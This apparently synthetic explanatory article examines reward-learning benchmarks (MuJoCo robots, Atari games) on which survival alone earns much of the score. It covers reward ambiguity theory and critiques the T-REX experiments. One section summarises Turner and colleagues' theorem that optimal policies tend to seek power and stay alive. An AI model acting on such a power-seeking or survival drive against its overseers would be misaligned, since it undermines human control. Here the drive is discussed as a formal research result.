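# Reward-learning benchmarks whose intended task coincides with a generic skill

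## What it means for a benchmark's task to coincide with a generic skill

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from evidence such as demonstrations or rankings of behaviour. The methods represent this as a reward function, which assigns a number to each moment of an agent's behaviour, and a training algorithm then produces an agent that collects as much of that reward as it can. Researchers typically test the methods on benchmarks built for other purposes, many of them simulated robots that should run forward or Atari 2600 video games. A generic skill is an ability that helps with many different goals, such as keeping balance or staying alive. On some of these benchmarks, a generic skill alone is enough to get a good part of the score, so a high score does not show whether the method inferred the intended task, meaning the specific thing that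 the designer or demonstrator wanted done.

The Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose task is to hop forward. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used it to test their method, T-REX, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. They gave T-REX recordings of mediocre hopping, ranked from worst to best, without the benchmark's own score. T-REX fitted a reward function to the ranking, and an agent trained on that function travelled farther than the robots in the recordings. Brown and colleagues took this as evidence that the method could infer the demonstrator's goal and outperform the demonstrator at it.

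Other reward functions might have produced the same hopping. A Hopper that tips over stops moving forward, so any reward that teaches balance removes the main obstacle to travelling far. A reward for moving fast in either direction, or for reaching unfamiliar positions, could then make the robot travel far forward if it happened to set off in the right direction. The distance alone doesn't show which of these rewards the agent was following.

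### Agents, rewards and episodes

An agent is a program that acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives an observation and sends back an action. For the Hopper, the observation is eleven numbers, mostly joint angles and velocities, and the action is three torques, one for each joint. The agent's policy maps each situation to probabilities over actions. An episode is one run from a starting position to an end, and a trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in all or part of an episode.

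Each step carries a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is 1 or slightly less, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error to try to increase the expected return.

Many environments use early termination: the episode stops when the agent falls or dies, and in a few cases when it succeeds. According to the documentation of the `imitation` software library, ending hopeless episodes early means that more of the training data comes from moments when the agent's actions still matter. But early termination also changes which behavior a reward function encourages. If the reward is positive at every step, an agent that falls loses all the reward that would have followed, so it has a reason to stay up whatever else the reward measures, whereas if the reward is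 negative at every step, the best policy is to fall quickly.

This can happen unintentionally. In their Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues passed the reward network's output through a sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1, to keep the agent's rewards on a manageable scale. As a result, every further step of play added to the return, even if the network had learned nothing about the game.

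### Hiding the reward

The usual test of a reward-learning method has five steps:

1. Take a reinforcement-learning benchmark and withhold its reward from the learner. This withheld rule is the true reward.
2. Collect feedback on behaviour in the benchmark.
3. Fit a reward function that predicts the feedback.
4. Train an agent on the fitted function.
5. Bring back the true reward, and use it only to grade the trained agent.

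Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, ran an early large version on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. Their contractors read a description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better clip of each pair. (Collection, fitting and training ran side by side, so that new clips came from the improving agent.) If R₁ and R₂ are the fitted rewards summed over two clips, the model gives the probability that a person prefers the first clip as

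exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

and training adjusts the fitted function until these probabilities match the choices people made. T-REX uses the same formula, with a ranking in place of the contractors. With 700 human comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched, on the robotics tasks, agents that had trained on the true reward directly.

The procedure is appealing because it produces a score without anyone having to watch and judge videos. But Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that these environments were designed to be hard for reinforcement learning and are not necessarily good tests of learning from feedback, "since the environment may by itself provide information about the desired behavior". In many Atari games, an agent gets stuck or dies unless it makes the moves that lead to winning, so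 even an agent whose only goal is to see more of the game has to play fairly well.

Christiano and colleagues had already noticed part of this problem: termination conditions gave information about the task even when the reward was hidden, so they removed those conditions. In the robotics tasks, they replaced early termination with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of postures, which the agent had to learn from feedback like the rest of the reward. In the Atari games, the agent received no signal when it lost a life or when the game ended. *imitation* (2022), the paper that describes the library, likewise advises against environments with variable-length episodes because they have confounded earlier evaluations. Fixing the episode length removes this source of information but doesn't change the physics, which still prevent a Hopper from hopping once it has fallen over.

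### How the locomotion scores are built

The running robots live in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and the Farama Foundation maintains the standard versions in a collection called Gymnasium. Hundreds if not thousands of papers have used them, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, which also says that the robot models date from around 2012, do not resemble real robots, and no longer defeat the best training algorithms. The reference pages for Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Half Cheetah* and *Ant* give these default rules, where v is forward velocity in metres per second, ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared torques and ‖F‖² is the sum of the squared contact forces, after clipping:

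| Task | Reward per step | What ends the episode early |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | Torso drops to 0.7 m or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), or a state value runs out of bounds |
| HalfCheetah | v − 0.1‖a‖² | Nothing |
| Ant | 1 + v − 0.5‖a‖² − 0.0005‖F‖² | Torso height leaves the range 0.2 to 1.0 m, or a state value stops being finite |

The 1 in two of the formulas is the alive bonus, a fixed reward for every step on which the robot has not fallen. The torque term is the control cost. Every episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

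A Hopper that stays upright on the spot for a full episode collects 1,000 points from the alive bonus, less a control cost of at most 3. That is about a quarter of the 3,800-point reward threshold listed in the documentation (a later section discusses an agent that stands still). Each step lasts 0.008 seconds, so a full episode lasts eight seconds and each metre of progress adds 125 points. Earning the remaining 2,800 points therefore requires 22.4 metres of hopping.

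For the Ant, a four-legged robot, a step lasts 0.05 seconds and a metre adds only 20 points, so standing still for a full episode earns as much as walking 50 metres. However, the Ant has a heavier control cost. Eight torques at full strength subtract 4 points a step, four times the alive bonus, so an Ant that survives while thrashing about can finish well below zero. Early termination depends on the torso's height but not its tilt, so an Ant can count as alive without being upright.

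HalfCheetah has no alive bonus and no failure condition that ends an episode early, so survival adds nothing to the score and the generic skill that could matter is running. A motionless cheetah scores zero, and one that runs backward gets a negative score. An agent that had learned to run without preferring a direction would score very well or very badly, depending on which way it went.

Published results do not all follow these rules. Before version 5, the Hopper and the Ant received the alive bonus even on steps when they were down. With early termination, this adds one point per episode. The Ant's contact cost was optional in version 4 and is now always included.

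### How the game scores are built

The Atari games have no alive bonus. Their scores depend on survival to very different degrees.

In Breakout, the player has five lives and moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, scoring points for each brick destroyed. A player who keeps the ball in play long enough will destroy bricks even without trying to. However, according to the Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, the game does not serve the ball until the player presses the fire button. An agent that never presses it scores no points, but its game never ends, which is the best possible outcome for an agent that cares only about staying alive.

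In Pong, an agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when it passes its own, according to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page. An agent that returns every ball but never gets one past its opponent scores zero, which is much better than losing every rally but is not a win.

Enduro is a motor race with one point for each car overtaken. According to the Farama Foundation's *Enduro* page, an agent must pass 200 cars on the first day and 300 on each day after that, or the game ends. Survival and overtaking are therefore almost the same thing over a long game, but they have little to do with each other within the first day. The best Enduro demonstration that Brown and colleagues gave T-REX passed 84 cars, so every demonstration missed the first quota and should have ended at about the same moment. Their lengths could hardly have indicated which one was better.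 The trained agent averaged 587 cars, enough to reach a third day.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among sharks, enemy submarines and stranded divers. According to the Farama Foundation's *Seaquest* page, shooting a shark or an enemy submarine earns 20 points at first and rescuing a diver earns 50. Both values rise as the game goes on, and the player gets a bonus for any oxygen left on surfacing. The player loses the submarine by touching anything except a diver or by running out of oxygen. A cautious player could survive by dodging and surfacing on time while largely neglecting shooting and rescuing, which earn most of the points.

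### Strict and loose coincidence

Let G be a reward that gives points only for the generic skill, such as one point for every step alive, and let R be the true reward. The skill and the task coincide strictly when every policy that gets the highest possible return under G also gets the highest possible return under R. For example, in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the true reward is one point for every step the pole stays up, so R and G are the same function.

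The coincidence is loose when policies that do better under G also do better under R over the range of skill that an experiment covers, but this stops holding at some level. That level is about 1,000 points for the Hopper and zero for Pong, where two experiments show agents approaching it. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. Brown and colleagues found that the reward T-REX learned for Pong favoured long games without a clear win or loss. The agent trained on that reward averaged −2, against −6 for the best demonstration, so Pong counted among the seven games out of eight on which T-REX beat its demonstrator, although the learned reward suggests that T-REX had not learned that the aim of Pong is to win.

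Under strict coincidence, no score can show whether an agent is pursuing the task or the skill. Under loose coincidence, a score well above the parting level rules out that skill as the whole explanation, but it may not rule out another. For example, a Hopper that scores 3,000 points has done more than stay upright, but a reward for speed in any direction might have produced the same score.

Finding out which kind of coincidence a benchmark has in practice requires training agents and observing their behavior, because the reward formulas alone do not determine it. A reward of one point per step is the same for a Hopper that stands, one that hops on the spot and one that drifts forward, so the training algorithm and the robot's body determine which behavior appears. The result may not hold for other implementations of the same benchmark. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) compared different implementations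 of the Hopper and reports that conclusions about learning algorithms drawn on one did not carry over to the others.

### Wrong-reward controls

A score is evidence that a method captured someone's intent only to the extent that a reward containing no information about that intent would have scored lower. Suppose an agent trained on a learned reward gets 3,000 points on the Hopper, and an identical agent trained on a constant reward gets 1,000. Only the 2,000-point difference is evidence that the method captured the intent. If the constant reward had produced 2,900 points, the difference would be 100, which is very little evidence.

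A wrong-reward control supplies the lower number. The experimenter keeps the environment, training algorithm and amount of training the same, replaces the learned reward with one that is trivial (zero everywhere, or a constant), random or reversed, and grades the agent on the true reward. Comparing a new method with older ones can't replace this control. On Pong, both methods compared with T-REX scored −21, so they failed at the game, but those scores don't establish what an agent with an uninformative reward would have scored.

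Brown and colleagues ran one such control on the robots. Their agents received the learned reward plus the benchmark's control cost, and they checked that the control cost alone did not produce forward movement. They also graded the robots by distance travelled, which excludes the alive bonus, so a motionless Hopper scores roughly zero. Both choices make their locomotion result stronger than if they had reported only the return. However, the control is easy to beat because a penalty on torque favours stillness, making it one of the wrong rewards least likely to make a robot run. A constant reward for staying up, or a reward for movement of any kind, would have been a harder comparison.

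## Theory: why a score can fail to tell one goal from another

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of reward learning that starts from demonstrations. The algorithm looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions fit a given policy and found a great many, even when the whole policy and the workings of the environment are known exactly.

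Their condition is a list of inequalities. For every state s and every action a,

return from following the policy at s ≥ return from taking a at s and then following the policy

where both returns are expected values. For a fixed environment and policy, each side is a weighted sum of the rewards in the various states, so each inequality cuts the space of reward functions along a flat boundary and keeps one side. A reward of zero everywhere always survives, because both sides of every inequality are then zero. An agent that gets nothing for anything has no reason to prefer one policy to another, so the demonstrator's policy is as good as any.

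Ng and Russell responded by choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. This is a sensible way to pick a candidate, but it adds no evidence about what the demonstrator wanted. A more recent approach is to estimate the whole set of rewards that fit and postpone the choice. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli extend this approach to recorded data in *Offline Inverse RL*.

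### When the ambiguity matters

Some differences between reward functions are harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode the additions cancel, because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. If the potential is zero at the end state, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, which the agent can't change. A designer could add reward when the Hopper raises its torso and subtract the same amount when it lowers it again, and the best policy would stay the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change preserves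 the best policy in every environment.

Within a single environment, the optimal policies constrain the reward much less. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition for two reward functions to have the same optimal policies. A new reward function keeps the original optimal policies if each state can be assigned a value that the original best actions achieve exactly in expectation and all other actions fall short of. The values can be any numbers, and the shortfall can be tiny or enormous. Perfect demonstrations of hopping are therefore compatible with a reward under which falling over is a disaster and with one under which it is only slightly worse than hopping.

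For many purposes this doesn't matter. To train an agent in the environment where the data came from, any reward with the right optimal policies will do, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data are good enough for that. Error-free comparisons in environments with an element of chance are an exception, because they show which outcome is better but not by how much. The tests in the previous section stay within one environment, so an agent can get a perfect score even if its learned reward is wrong in ways that would matter in another environment.

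Two rewards that fit the same behavior can differ when the environment changes. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either state has the same average as a reward of 2 for A and 0 for B, so an agent's choices can't show which of the two it is following. If the action always leads to B in a new environment, the first reward is 1 and the second is 0. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment responds differently to an action, the learned reward can have any average value and still fit the old data. The proof requires rewards that can depend on where an action leads, which is a common but not universal definition.

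### Why survival suits most goals

Some behaviours are optimal for many more reward functions than others. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Staying alive is one way to do that.

They count reward functions by taking any assignment of rewards to states and shuffling the same numbers among the states in every possible way. In their sense, an action tends to be optimal if it is at least as good as the alternative for at least half of the shuffled versions. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and it needs a symmetry: after some relabelling of states, the futures open to the agent after one action must include a copy of the futures open after the other.

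Suppose an agent in a game can either lose at once and stay on the game-over screen for good, or continue and settle in one of three other states. To maximise its average reward per step, it should go to the state with the highest reward. If the four rewards are all different, a quarter of the ways to assign them to the states put the highest on the game-over screen, so three quarters of the reward functions favour continuing. Turner and colleagues proved a general lower bound of one half on this fraction. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the bound to three quarters for a toy environment and showed that more symmetry strengthens the tendency. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

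Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state, which is roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent could expect from that state onward, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the game-over screen has a power of 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever the reward there is. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

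If this result carries over to benchmarks, a learned reward could be wrong in almost any way and still favour survival. But the theorem is about optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave the extension to learned policies for future work. This is a serious limitation here because an agent with limited training may never find the optimal policy. Another limitation is that the shuffling gives every arrangement equal weight, whereas the rewards a neural network learns are not a random sample of the possible ones. Turner and colleagues point out that power depends on which rewards go into the average. For example, if the only reward is on the game-over screen, that screen has the most power.

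The theorem also treats the end of an episode differently from standard practice. The shuffling can assign any reward to the game-over screen, but training software usually treats the reward after the end as zero. Whether an agent gains by surviving then depends on whether the rewards before the end are positive or negative.

### A constant reward under early termination

Suppose an agent gets the same reward c at every step and the episode lasts T steps. Its return is

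c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

With a constant reward of c per step and γ = 0.99, an agent that falls at step 50 gets a return of about 39.5c, and one that lasts 1,000 steps gets about 100c. Surviving therefore gives a higher return if c is positive and a lower one if c is negative. When every episode has the same length, a constant reward gives all policies the same return, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

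A learned reward that varies can have the same effect if all its values have the same sign. Suppose a reward network gives 0.6 per step for what the demonstrator wanted and 0.4 for everything else. An agent that does the right thing and falls at step 50 gets 23.7, and one that does the wrong thing for 1,000 steps gets 40. The network has correctly learned which behaviour is better, but the agent still does better by surviving. (Training on recorded data can favour survival by another route, which a later section covers.)

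To cancel the effect, the agent would have to keep receiving c after the episode ends. At γ = 0.99, those missing rewards are worth 99c when the agent falls. Adding them gives every episode a return of c/(1 − γ), regardless of its length.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this sign bias in adversarial imitation learning. Methods of this type train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and reward the agent for behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. Let D be the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that a given step came from the expert. Researchers have turned D into a reward in several ways:

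| Reward per step | Sign | Effect when the end of the episode counts as zero |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | Pays the agent for every extra step |
| log D | Never positive | Charges the agent for every extra step |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | Tends to be negative early in training, so agents often learn to end the episode |

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the formula −log(1 − D) without a learned discriminator by training a Hopper with D fixed at 0.5, which makes the reward a constant of about 0.69. The agent saw no demonstrations, yet it scored around 1,000 points, about a third of the expert's score and more than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A Hopper that stands still for a full episode gets close to the same score from the alive bonus, although the score alone doesn't show that the agent did this. They conclude that an agent's performance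 with this formula is hard to credit to the learned reward, because a strictly positive reward is often enough to solve the task.

The same bias is harmful when the task is to finish quickly. In an example with three states, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. An imitator could take a detour by going back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. A fully trained discriminator gives the step back a reward of zero, because the expert never takes it. It assigns D = 1/2 to the step from 1 to 2 and D = 2/3 to the final step, so their rewards are 0.69 and 1.10. With γ = 0.99, the imitator gets a return of 2.44 by taking the detour and only 1.78 by following the expert's route.

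Kostrikov and colleagues saw a failure of this kind on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. With −log(1 − D) as the reward, the agent completely failed to imitate the expert, even with 600 demonstrations. They fixed this by treating the end of an episode as a state like any other and learning a reward for it, so that the discriminator could estimate whether the expert would have ended up there. With this change, the agent quickly learned the task.

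### Why rankings should help

Demonstrations show only what the demonstrator did, while a ranking also contains information about worse behaviour. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, analysed how much this helps, as part of the theory behind the D-REX method.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state such as height or forward speed. If w is the list of weights and Φ lists a trajectory's feature totals (discounted in the same way as the return), the trajectory's return is w·Φ, the sum of each weight times its feature total. Ranking trajectory j above trajectory i then means that

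w·(Φⱼ − Φᵢ) > 0

This inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half with a flat surface through the origin. The true weights are on one side, and the ranking rules out the other.

In an example from their proofs, an agent chooses between three actions, and the expert always picks the best. The demonstrations don't show whether the other two actions are equally bad or one is far worse, but ranking all three settles their order. More generally, a complete ranking never leaves more possible weights than knowing only the best policy does, because it includes all the comparisons that put the best policy on top, along with others.

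Brown and colleagues add that a strict ranking rules out a reward that is zero everywhere or constant. This always holds for zero, which gives every trajectory the same return, but it holds for other constants only when the trajectories have the same length. If the better trajectories are also longer, a positive constant ranks them all correctly, by the formula from the previous subsection.

Their main result is that, after k random comparisons, only 1/2^k of the wrong hypotheses are left. Three comparisons remove 87.5% of them, and seven remove more than 99%. They argue that each comparison makes a random cut through the origin, which removes about half of the remaining hypotheses.

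The second half of that argument is a simplification, because the surviving hypotheses tend to resemble the truth and are therefore harder to eliminate than the original ones. If a wrong set of weights points 10 degrees away from the true one, a random comparison has only a 10/180 (about 6%) chance of eliminating it. With two features, the expected share of wrong hypotheses left after k comparisons, averaged over all directions, is 1/(k + 1), so three comparisons would leave a quarter of them instead of the estimated eighth. The estimate is better when there are many features, because most wrong directions are then nearly at right angles to the true one, and each of the first few comparisons removes almost half of the remaining hypotheses.

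Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a weighted sum of features. They show that unlimited comparisons between all possible pieces of trajectory fully determine the reward, except for transitions that can never happen, if people's choices follow the probability formula that Christiano and colleagues used. Both results depend on many different kinds of comparisons.

### When all the comparisons are alike

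A learning agent may not supply that variety. Reward learning can use checkpoints, saved copies of a learner at different moments of its training, and rank later ones above earlier ones. Here is an invented example. Three checkpoints have these scores on two features, survival and progress towards the goal:

| Checkpoint | Survival | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
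| Late | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The reward is a weight for survival times the survival score, plus a weight for the goal times the goal score. Ranking the middle checkpoint above the early one requires

0.3 × (survival weight) + 0.3 × (goal weight) > 0

The other two comparisons have 0.4 and 0.7 in place of 0.3, so all three impose the same condition, that the weights add up to more than zero. A reward for survival alone and a reward for the goal alone both satisfy it. So does a reward with weights of 1 for survival and −0.5 for the goal, under which the agent loses points for making progress.

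Together, the three comparisons remove half of the possible directions. Three random comparisons would have removed 87.5% by the D-REX formula, or an expected 75% by the exact calculation for two features. Adding a thousand more checkpoints with equal scores on both features would not remove any more directions. Knowing how strongly someone prefers one checkpoint to another wouldn't help either, because the strength depends only on the sum of the two weights.

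One trajectory of a different kind is enough to separate survival from the goal. Suppose an agent survives well but hardly makes progress, with scores of (0.9, 0.1), and someone ranks it below even the early checkpoint. This requires

−0.7 × (survival weight) + 0.1 × (goal weight) > 0

so the goal weight must be more than seven times the survival weight. The reward for survival alone is now impossible, and about 15% of the original directions remain.

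The problem in this example arises because the two abilities improve together. If a learner instead mastered survival first, reaching (0.9, 0.1), and only later moved to (0.9, 0.9), comparing those two checkpoints would be useful by itself. Survival is the same at both, so only a positive goal weight can explain why the later one is better. How much a learner's history reveals therefore depends on the order in which it learns its skills.

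D-REX might have the same problem, although it doesn't use a learner's history. It trains a copy of the demonstrator, makes the copy act at random more and more often, and ranks the noisier behaviour lower. Random actions are likely to harm both survival and progress. The section on video games describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues checked whether D-REX had learned more than a bonus for staying alive.

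### Choosing environments that separate the candidates

Changing the environment can also provide more varied evidence. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an experimenter who chooses several environments and watches the same demonstrator in each. Each environment rules out some reward functions, leaving only those that fit the behaviour in all of them.

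Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity comes from the way people write rewards down. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged in every environment, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states give the same incentives. (Adding a constant is harmless here because their model has no early termination, so an end state receives the constant like any other state.) Experimental ambiguity remains when the environments tried so far don't distinguish between rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

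They prove that an experimenter with complete freedom over how actions lead from state to state can eliminate the experimental ambiguity with a small, logarithmic number of environments. To see how so few can be enough, suppose the experimenter already knows the best and worst states and scales their rewards to 1 and 0. In every other state, the demonstrator can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state with probability 1/2 and to the worst state otherwise. If the demonstrator stays, the state's reward is at least 1/2, and if it gambles, the reward is at most 1/2. In the next environment, the experimenter adjusts the odds to halve the remaining range again. After ten environments, the experimenter knows the reward of every state to within about a thousandth.

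Amin and Singh showed that when only a fixed collection of environments is available, repeatedly choosing the most informative one comes close to the best possible selection. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that observing a demonstrator who acts with some randomness in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity. Amin, Jiang and Singh studied an agent that works through a sequence of tasks on a person's behalf and receives a demonstration whenever its choices surprise the person.

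In the survival example, it would help to test the demonstrator in an environment where reaching the goal ends the episode. A demonstrator who goes straight to the goal can't be trying to live as long as possible. However, no number of such experiments can rule out a reward of zero everywhere, since any behaviour is optimal under it. Amin and Singh therefore require their algorithm to identify the reward only when the demonstrator's true reward is not constant. They also assume that the demonstrator acts optimally in every environment, which is a strong assumption for a person facing an unfamiliar game and a stronger one for an agent that is still learning.

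## The claim under test: inferring a goal by watching a learner improve

An agent that is still learning lets an observer see how its behaviour changes, which an expert can't. If these changes are improvements, they should indicate what the agent is trying to achieve. In the paper that introduced T-REX, Brown and colleagues claimed that their method can "extrapolate intention by simply watching a learner noisily improve at a task over time". Their evidence is one experiment on three simulated robots. It reuses the set-up of their main experiments, in which the true reward supplied the ranking.

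### How T-REX turns a ranking into a reward

T-REX trains a neural network that assigns a reward to each observation. The training loss for a pair of recordings is −log P, where P is the probability that the preference formula from the first section gives to the better recording. If the predicted rewards have the same sum in both recordings, P is 1/2 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the better recording's sum is 2 higher, the loss falls to about 0.13. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss over many pairs.

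Nine recordings make only 36 pairs, which is very little data for a neural network. Brown and colleagues therefore trained on short pieces of the recordings. For the robots, they drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step pieces and gave each piece the rank of the recording it came from. This gives the network far more examples, but some of the labels are wrong because a good run can contain a bad stretch.

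When the pieces being compared are equal in length, adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes both sums by the same amount and leaves the loss unchanged. The ranking therefore can't determine whether the rewards are positive or negative. Under early termination, the sign affects whether the agent gains by staying up, so a T-REX reward might encourage or discourage survival for reasons unrelated to the ranking.

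To reduce overfitting, Brown and colleagues trained five networks on different random pairs, divided each network's output by its standard deviation and averaged the results. They added the benchmark's control cost to this average and trained a new agent on the total with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### Three robots that run forward

Brown and colleagues also used PPO to produce the recordings. For each robot, they trained an agent on the true reward for 500 training steps, saved a checkpoint every 5 steps and recorded 1,000 steps of behaviour from each checkpoint. They kept only the worst recordings, in overlapping sets called stages. For HalfCheetah, the three stages contained the worst 9, 12 and 24 recordings.

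The table gives the distance travelled in metres. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) is a method of the type described in the previous section. The last column is for an agent trained directly on the true reward.

| Robot and stage | Best recording | T-REX, ranked by true return | T-REX, ranked by training time | GAIL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
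| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 8.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

With true rankings, T-REX beat the best recording in seven of the eight conditions. The HalfCheetah results are the most impressive, since that robot can't score by surviving and GAIL never matched the best recording. In the first stage, the learner was still crawling. The agent T-REX trained also crawled, but almost four times as far.

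The Hopper results are harder to interpret because GAIL, which is designed to imitate the demonstrator rather than improve on it, beat the best recording in all three stages and more than doubled its score in two. A method can therefore outperform a mediocre Hopper demonstrator without extrapolating the demonstrator's intentions. If this version of GAIL used the reward formula that is never negative, one possible explanation is the survival bias that Kostrikov and colleagues described.

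T-REX's results on Ant are weak. In the first stage it covered five metres, which is more than the best recording but under 3% of the distance covered by an agent trained on the true reward. In the second stage it did far worse than the best recording.

### Ranking by training time

The claim about learners comes from an experiment in which Brown and colleagues ranked the same recordings from the learner's earliest to its latest, which required no judgement of quality. The results were comparable to those with true rankings in most stages, and the agents again beat the best recording in seven of eight conditions. Time-based ranking did better than true ranking in four conditions, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 57 metres in the third HalfCheetah stage.

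Brown and colleagues report that these agents outperformed GAIL everywhere except the second Ant stage. Their full results contain another exception, the third Hopper stage, where GAIL travelled 12.6 metres and the time-ranked agent 11.2.

The experiment shows that T-REX can work without anyone ranking the recordings. In a separate test on the first Hopper stage, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring recordings at random and found that T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the pairs. A learner that improves fairly steadily produces a time-based ranking close to the true one, so it is unsurprising that the two rankings gave similar results. However, the experiment still relied partly on the true reward, because the true returns determined which recordings went into each stage.

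The choice of tasks makes it hard to tell whether T-REX inferred an intention. All three robots had the same goal, to move forward as fast as possible without falling, so the eight conditions amount to repeated tests of a single goal. As the robots trained, their balance and coordination probably improved along with their speed. Training time shows only that later behaviour differs from earlier behaviour, and a reward for any of these abilities would rank the checkpoints in roughly the right order.

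A more demanding experiment would use two learners with the same body and different goals, such as one Hopper learning to hop forward and another backward. If T-REX can infer a goal from training order, the two resulting agents should move in opposite directions. Brown and colleagues report time-based results only for the robots, but they could also have tried time-based rankings on the Atari games, which have more varied goals. This would have required no new data, since the Atari recordings also came from PPO checkpoints.

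### Eight Atari games

For each game, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 full episodes from different checkpoints and ranked them by their true scores. They covered up the score and the number of lives on the screen so that the network couldn't use them. They repeated the experiment with rankings from crowd workers, who read a brief description of the game's goal and compared the recordings in pairs. Each T-REX score is an average over 30 plays of the game, taken from the best of three training runs.

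| Game | Best recording | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking | Crowd labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 | 63.0% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 | 79.6% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 | 80.4% |
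| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 | 84.7% |

These scores are harder to interpret because, in every game except Enduro, the piece from the better recording never started earlier than the piece from the worse one. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than choosing pieces at random. They suggest it likely helps in part by encouraging rewards that increase as the game progresses.

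Under this rule, a reward that simply rose with the time since the start of the game would sort every pair correctly, apart from ties, even if the recordings were ranked at random. The network isn't given the time, but the screen often shows how far a game has progressed. In Breakout, for example, the wall has more gaps later on. An agent trained on such a reward would try to reach the later parts of the game, which usually requires staying alive. The sigmoid described earlier also made every reward positive, so longer games gave more total reward in any case.

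Training T-REX on a shuffled ranking would have shown how much the start-time rule contributes by itself. The crowd rankings come closest to this test. In Beam Rider, more than a third of the crowd's labels were wrong, yet the agent scored slightly higher than with the true ranking. The ranking may have mattered little there, although a network can also average out a lot of noise. In Enduro, the one game without the start-time rule, the agent scored almost nothing with crowd rankings. But Enduro also had the least accurate labels, only slightly better than chance, so the missing rule may not explain the low score.

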